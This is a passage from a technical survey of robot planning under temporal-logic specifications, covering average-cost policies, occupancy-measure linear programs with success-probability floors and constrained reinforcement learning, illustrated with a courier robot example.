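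Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use robustness mainly to trigger transitions in reward machines. Several machines can run in parallel, and the agent receives a weighted sum of their rewards. During an episode, a monitor calculates the range in which the final robustness score must lie. For a formula that covers the whole episode, this range is not very informative until near the end, so they prefer formulas with short time intervals as triggers.

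### The cheapest way to keep succeeding

When several policies satisfy the robot's formula with probability 1, a planner can choose among them by cost. Ding and colleagues consider formulas of the form G F π ∧ ψ, where π marks the end of a round and ψ can be any LTL formula. Among the policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1, they look for the one with the lowest average cost per round.

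In a safe version of the courier example, the short route always leads to the store, while the long route leads there half the time and otherwise leaves the robot at home. The task is G F g. The short route uses 5 units of energy, each attempt at the long route uses 1, the way back uses 1 and waiting uses 0.1. A round uses 5 + 1 = 6 units by the short route and an average of 2 + 1 = 3 by the long one, which takes two attempts on average.

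Minimising the cost per step wouldn't work here. Waiting costs only 0.1 per step, so the robot could lower its average by making trips less and less often. It would still satisfy G F g, but the cost per round would grow without limit.

The optimality condition uses the average cost per round, λ, and a relative cost h(s) for each state:

h(s) = min over actions a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) h(s′) − λ · P(a round ends)].

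It subtracts λ once per round. For the courier, λ = 3, h(home) = 0 and h(store) = 1. At home, the short route gives 5 + 1 − 3 = 3, the long route gives 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, and waiting gives 0.1. The minimum is 0, which equals h(home), so the long route is optimal.

For a general formula, the method applies this condition inside each accepting end component that the robot can reach with probability 1, and sends the robot to the one with the lowest cost. In the main example, a robot moves among ten places and must drop off each item before it picks up the next. The product has 31 reachable states. From one initial policy, the algorithm lowered the average cost per pickup from 330 to 62.4. It found the optimum within two or three policy changes for every initial policy tested.

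The algorithm is guaranteed to find the optimum only if every memoryless policy in the component settles into a single set of states. Otherwise it may stop at a higher-cost policy that still satisfies the formula. The method also ignores the cost of reaching the component, because a one-off cost does not affect an average over an infinite run. Guo and Zavlanos count both costs and let the designer weight them. In their simulation with three base stations, the optimised robot roughly followed the shortest circuit, while a robot that cycled through all the permitted actions, as a standard construction does, wandered.

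### Trading success for cost

A user may also accept a lower chance of success if it saves enough time or energy. The short route gets the robot out of the house in one step, and the long route takes two steps on average. Suppose the delivery must succeed with probability at least 0.85, and the robot should leave the house as quickly as possible.

Let y_short, y_long and y_wait be the expected number of times the robot takes each action at home before the delivery. These numbers are called *occupancy measures*. The linear program is:

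minimise y_short + y_long + y_wait

subject to

- y_short + y_long + y_wait = 1 + 0.5 y_long + y_wait
- 0.8 y_short + 0.45 y_long ≥ 0.85
- y_short, y_long, y_wait ≥ 0.

The first constraint equates two ways of counting the robot's decisions at home, since the robot makes one at the start and another each time an action leaves it there. The second sets the minimum probability of success. The solution is y_short = 0.5, y_long = 1 and y_wait = 0, with a cost of 1.5 steps. The robot can achieve this by tossing a fair coin at the start to choose a route and then sticking to it. It then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85.

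A memoryless policy on the product can do the same. Dividing each y by the sum of the y values gives the probability of each action, so whenever the robot is at home, it takes the short route with probability 1/3 and the long one with probability 2/3. The long route is twice as likely because it takes two attempts on average.

| Policy before the delivery | Steps to leave home | Chance of success at the start | Chance of success if still at home after one step |
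|---|---|---|---|
| always short | 1 | 0.8 | cannot happen |
| always long | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| toss a coin once and keep to that route | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| short 1/3, long 2/3 at every step | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| long once, then short | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

Among deterministic memoryless policies, only "always long" meets the floor, so randomising saves half a step. The last row shows that extra memory can sometimes replace randomisation. But deterministic policies that leave home can only reach success probabilities of 0.8, 0.85, 0.875, 0.8875 and so on up to 0.9. For a floor of 0.86, the best deterministic policy tries the long route twice before the short one and takes 1.75 steps, while the best randomised policy takes 1.6.

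Guo and Zavlanos use the same kind of linear program. In their example, a robot had to reach a base past a cell that probably contained an obstacle. Allowing a failure probability of up to 0.4 reduced the expected cost from 33.7 to 12.6.

#### Learning with a floor

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, minimise cost while requiring a minimum probability of satisfying the specification, when the transition probabilities are unknown. They write specifications in signal temporal logic with deadlines, so a fixed number of steps is enough to tell whether a run succeeds. Their algorithm adds a penalty for failure to the cost, minimises the total with an ordinary learning algorithm, and adjusts the penalty according to whether the resulting policy meets the required probability.

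With a penalty of c steps per failure, the courier's total is 1 + 0.2c steps on the short route and 2 + 0.1c on the long one. The learner takes the short route if c is below 10, which leaves its success probability under the floor. If c is above 10, it takes the long route and is slower than necessary. No value of c makes the mixture the only optimal policy, so the algorithm averages the occupancy measures of all the policies it has tried and builds its final policy from the average.

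They tested it on two tasks for a simulated robot. In the first, it had to reach a region of a six-by-six grid and briefly stay there. In the second, it had to patrol two places on a smaller grid:

| Task | Required success | Lowest possible cost | Learned success | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach a region and stay | 0.5 | 5.881 | 0.501 | 6.284 |
| reach a region and stay | 0.9 | 7.494 | 0.897 | 7.589 |
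| patrol two places | 0.7 | 16.875 | 0.702 | 17.215 |

The learned policies are close to optimal, but one falls slightly below its floor. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the shortfall can be made as small as desired.

*Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, requires the specification to be met with probability 1 and maximises a discounted reward. One set of occupancy measures tracks the specification and another tracks the reward, and yes-or-no variables force both to describe the same deterministic policy. These variables make the problem harder to solve than an ordinary linear program. On a ten-by-ten grid, changing one reward from 10 to 50 increased the running time from 46 seconds to 85 minutes.

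The restriction to deterministic memoryless policies on the product also affects the result. Suppose the short route is safe, the task is F g, and the courier earns 1 for each step it waits at home, with γ = 0.9. Under such a policy, the courier must leave at once or never satisfy the task. The best it can do is go to the store, return home and wait there, which earns 0.9² / 0.1 = 8.1. If it instead leaves with probability 0.001 per step, it still gets to the store with probability 1, and earns about 9.98. Lowering the probability of leaving while keeping it above zero always earns more, so the unrestricted problem has no best policy.

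### Recent work on combined objectives

Two specifications can also compete. In their paper on switching policies, Xuan and Wang maximise the probability of one co-safe formula while keeping the probability of another above a floor. This differs from maximising the probability of satisfying both, because some runs may satisfy only one.

Xuan and Wang's policy has three modes. It starts with a mixture that balances the two formulas, and once the robot has satisfied one of them, it concentrates on the other. They prove that some policy of this kind is always optimal, and that it is memoryless on a product with one automaton for each formula.

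In one test, a robot on a four-by-five grid had to visit A and then B, while also visiting C with at least a set minimum probability. It had to pass traps to reach B and C. The constraint made no difference for minimums up to about 0.21, and no policy could meet it above 0.64. Between these values, the optimal policy randomised in only one cell, and raising the minimum changed only the probabilities in that cell. Solving the linear program took about 0.002 seconds for each minimum. The switching rule doesn't carry over directly to all of LTL, because a robot can never finish a task like G F g and move on to the other one.

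*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural networks to act, to handle larger problems. It turns violations of several formulas into costs, adds them with fixed weights, and maximises reward while limiting the expected discounted total cost. This limit is a weaker requirement than a minimum probability of satisfying the formulas. For example, if a fall has a cost of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a robot certain to fall at step 30 has an expected discounted cost of only 0.04.

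A floor that applies only at the start can also permit a plan that becomes unacceptable later. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore limits the expected future cost after every history that can occur, with a separate limit for each state. The same idea, applied to the courier's chance of success at home, would exclude "long once, then short", which starts with a 0.85 chance but drops to 0.8 if the first attempt leaves the robot at home. The policy that randomises at every step stays at 0.85 and would still be allowed.

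### When to add a reward or cost

A specification is enough without a reward function if some policy can satisfy it with positive probability, every increase in that probability is worth the resources it takes, and the user would accept any policy that maximizes the probability. The task of making one safe delivery meets these conditions if time and energy don't matter.

If the best probability of satisfying the formula is 0, the user can first try a weaker formula, such as one that requires only a fixed number of rounds. A formula can often express a deadline too, so "deliver within ten steps" needs no cost function. Numerical costs or rewards become necessary when the user cares about an average, such as energy per round, or about how many rounds the robot completes before an unavoidable failure.

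If cost only has to break ties, the planner can maximise the satisfaction probability first and minimise the cost second. If the user would give up some success to save effort, a floor on the satisfaction probability is easier to interpret than a penalty for failure. A floor of 0.85 means the robot must succeed at least 85% of the time, whereas the success rate that results from a penalty of ten steps per failure is unknown until someone solves the model.
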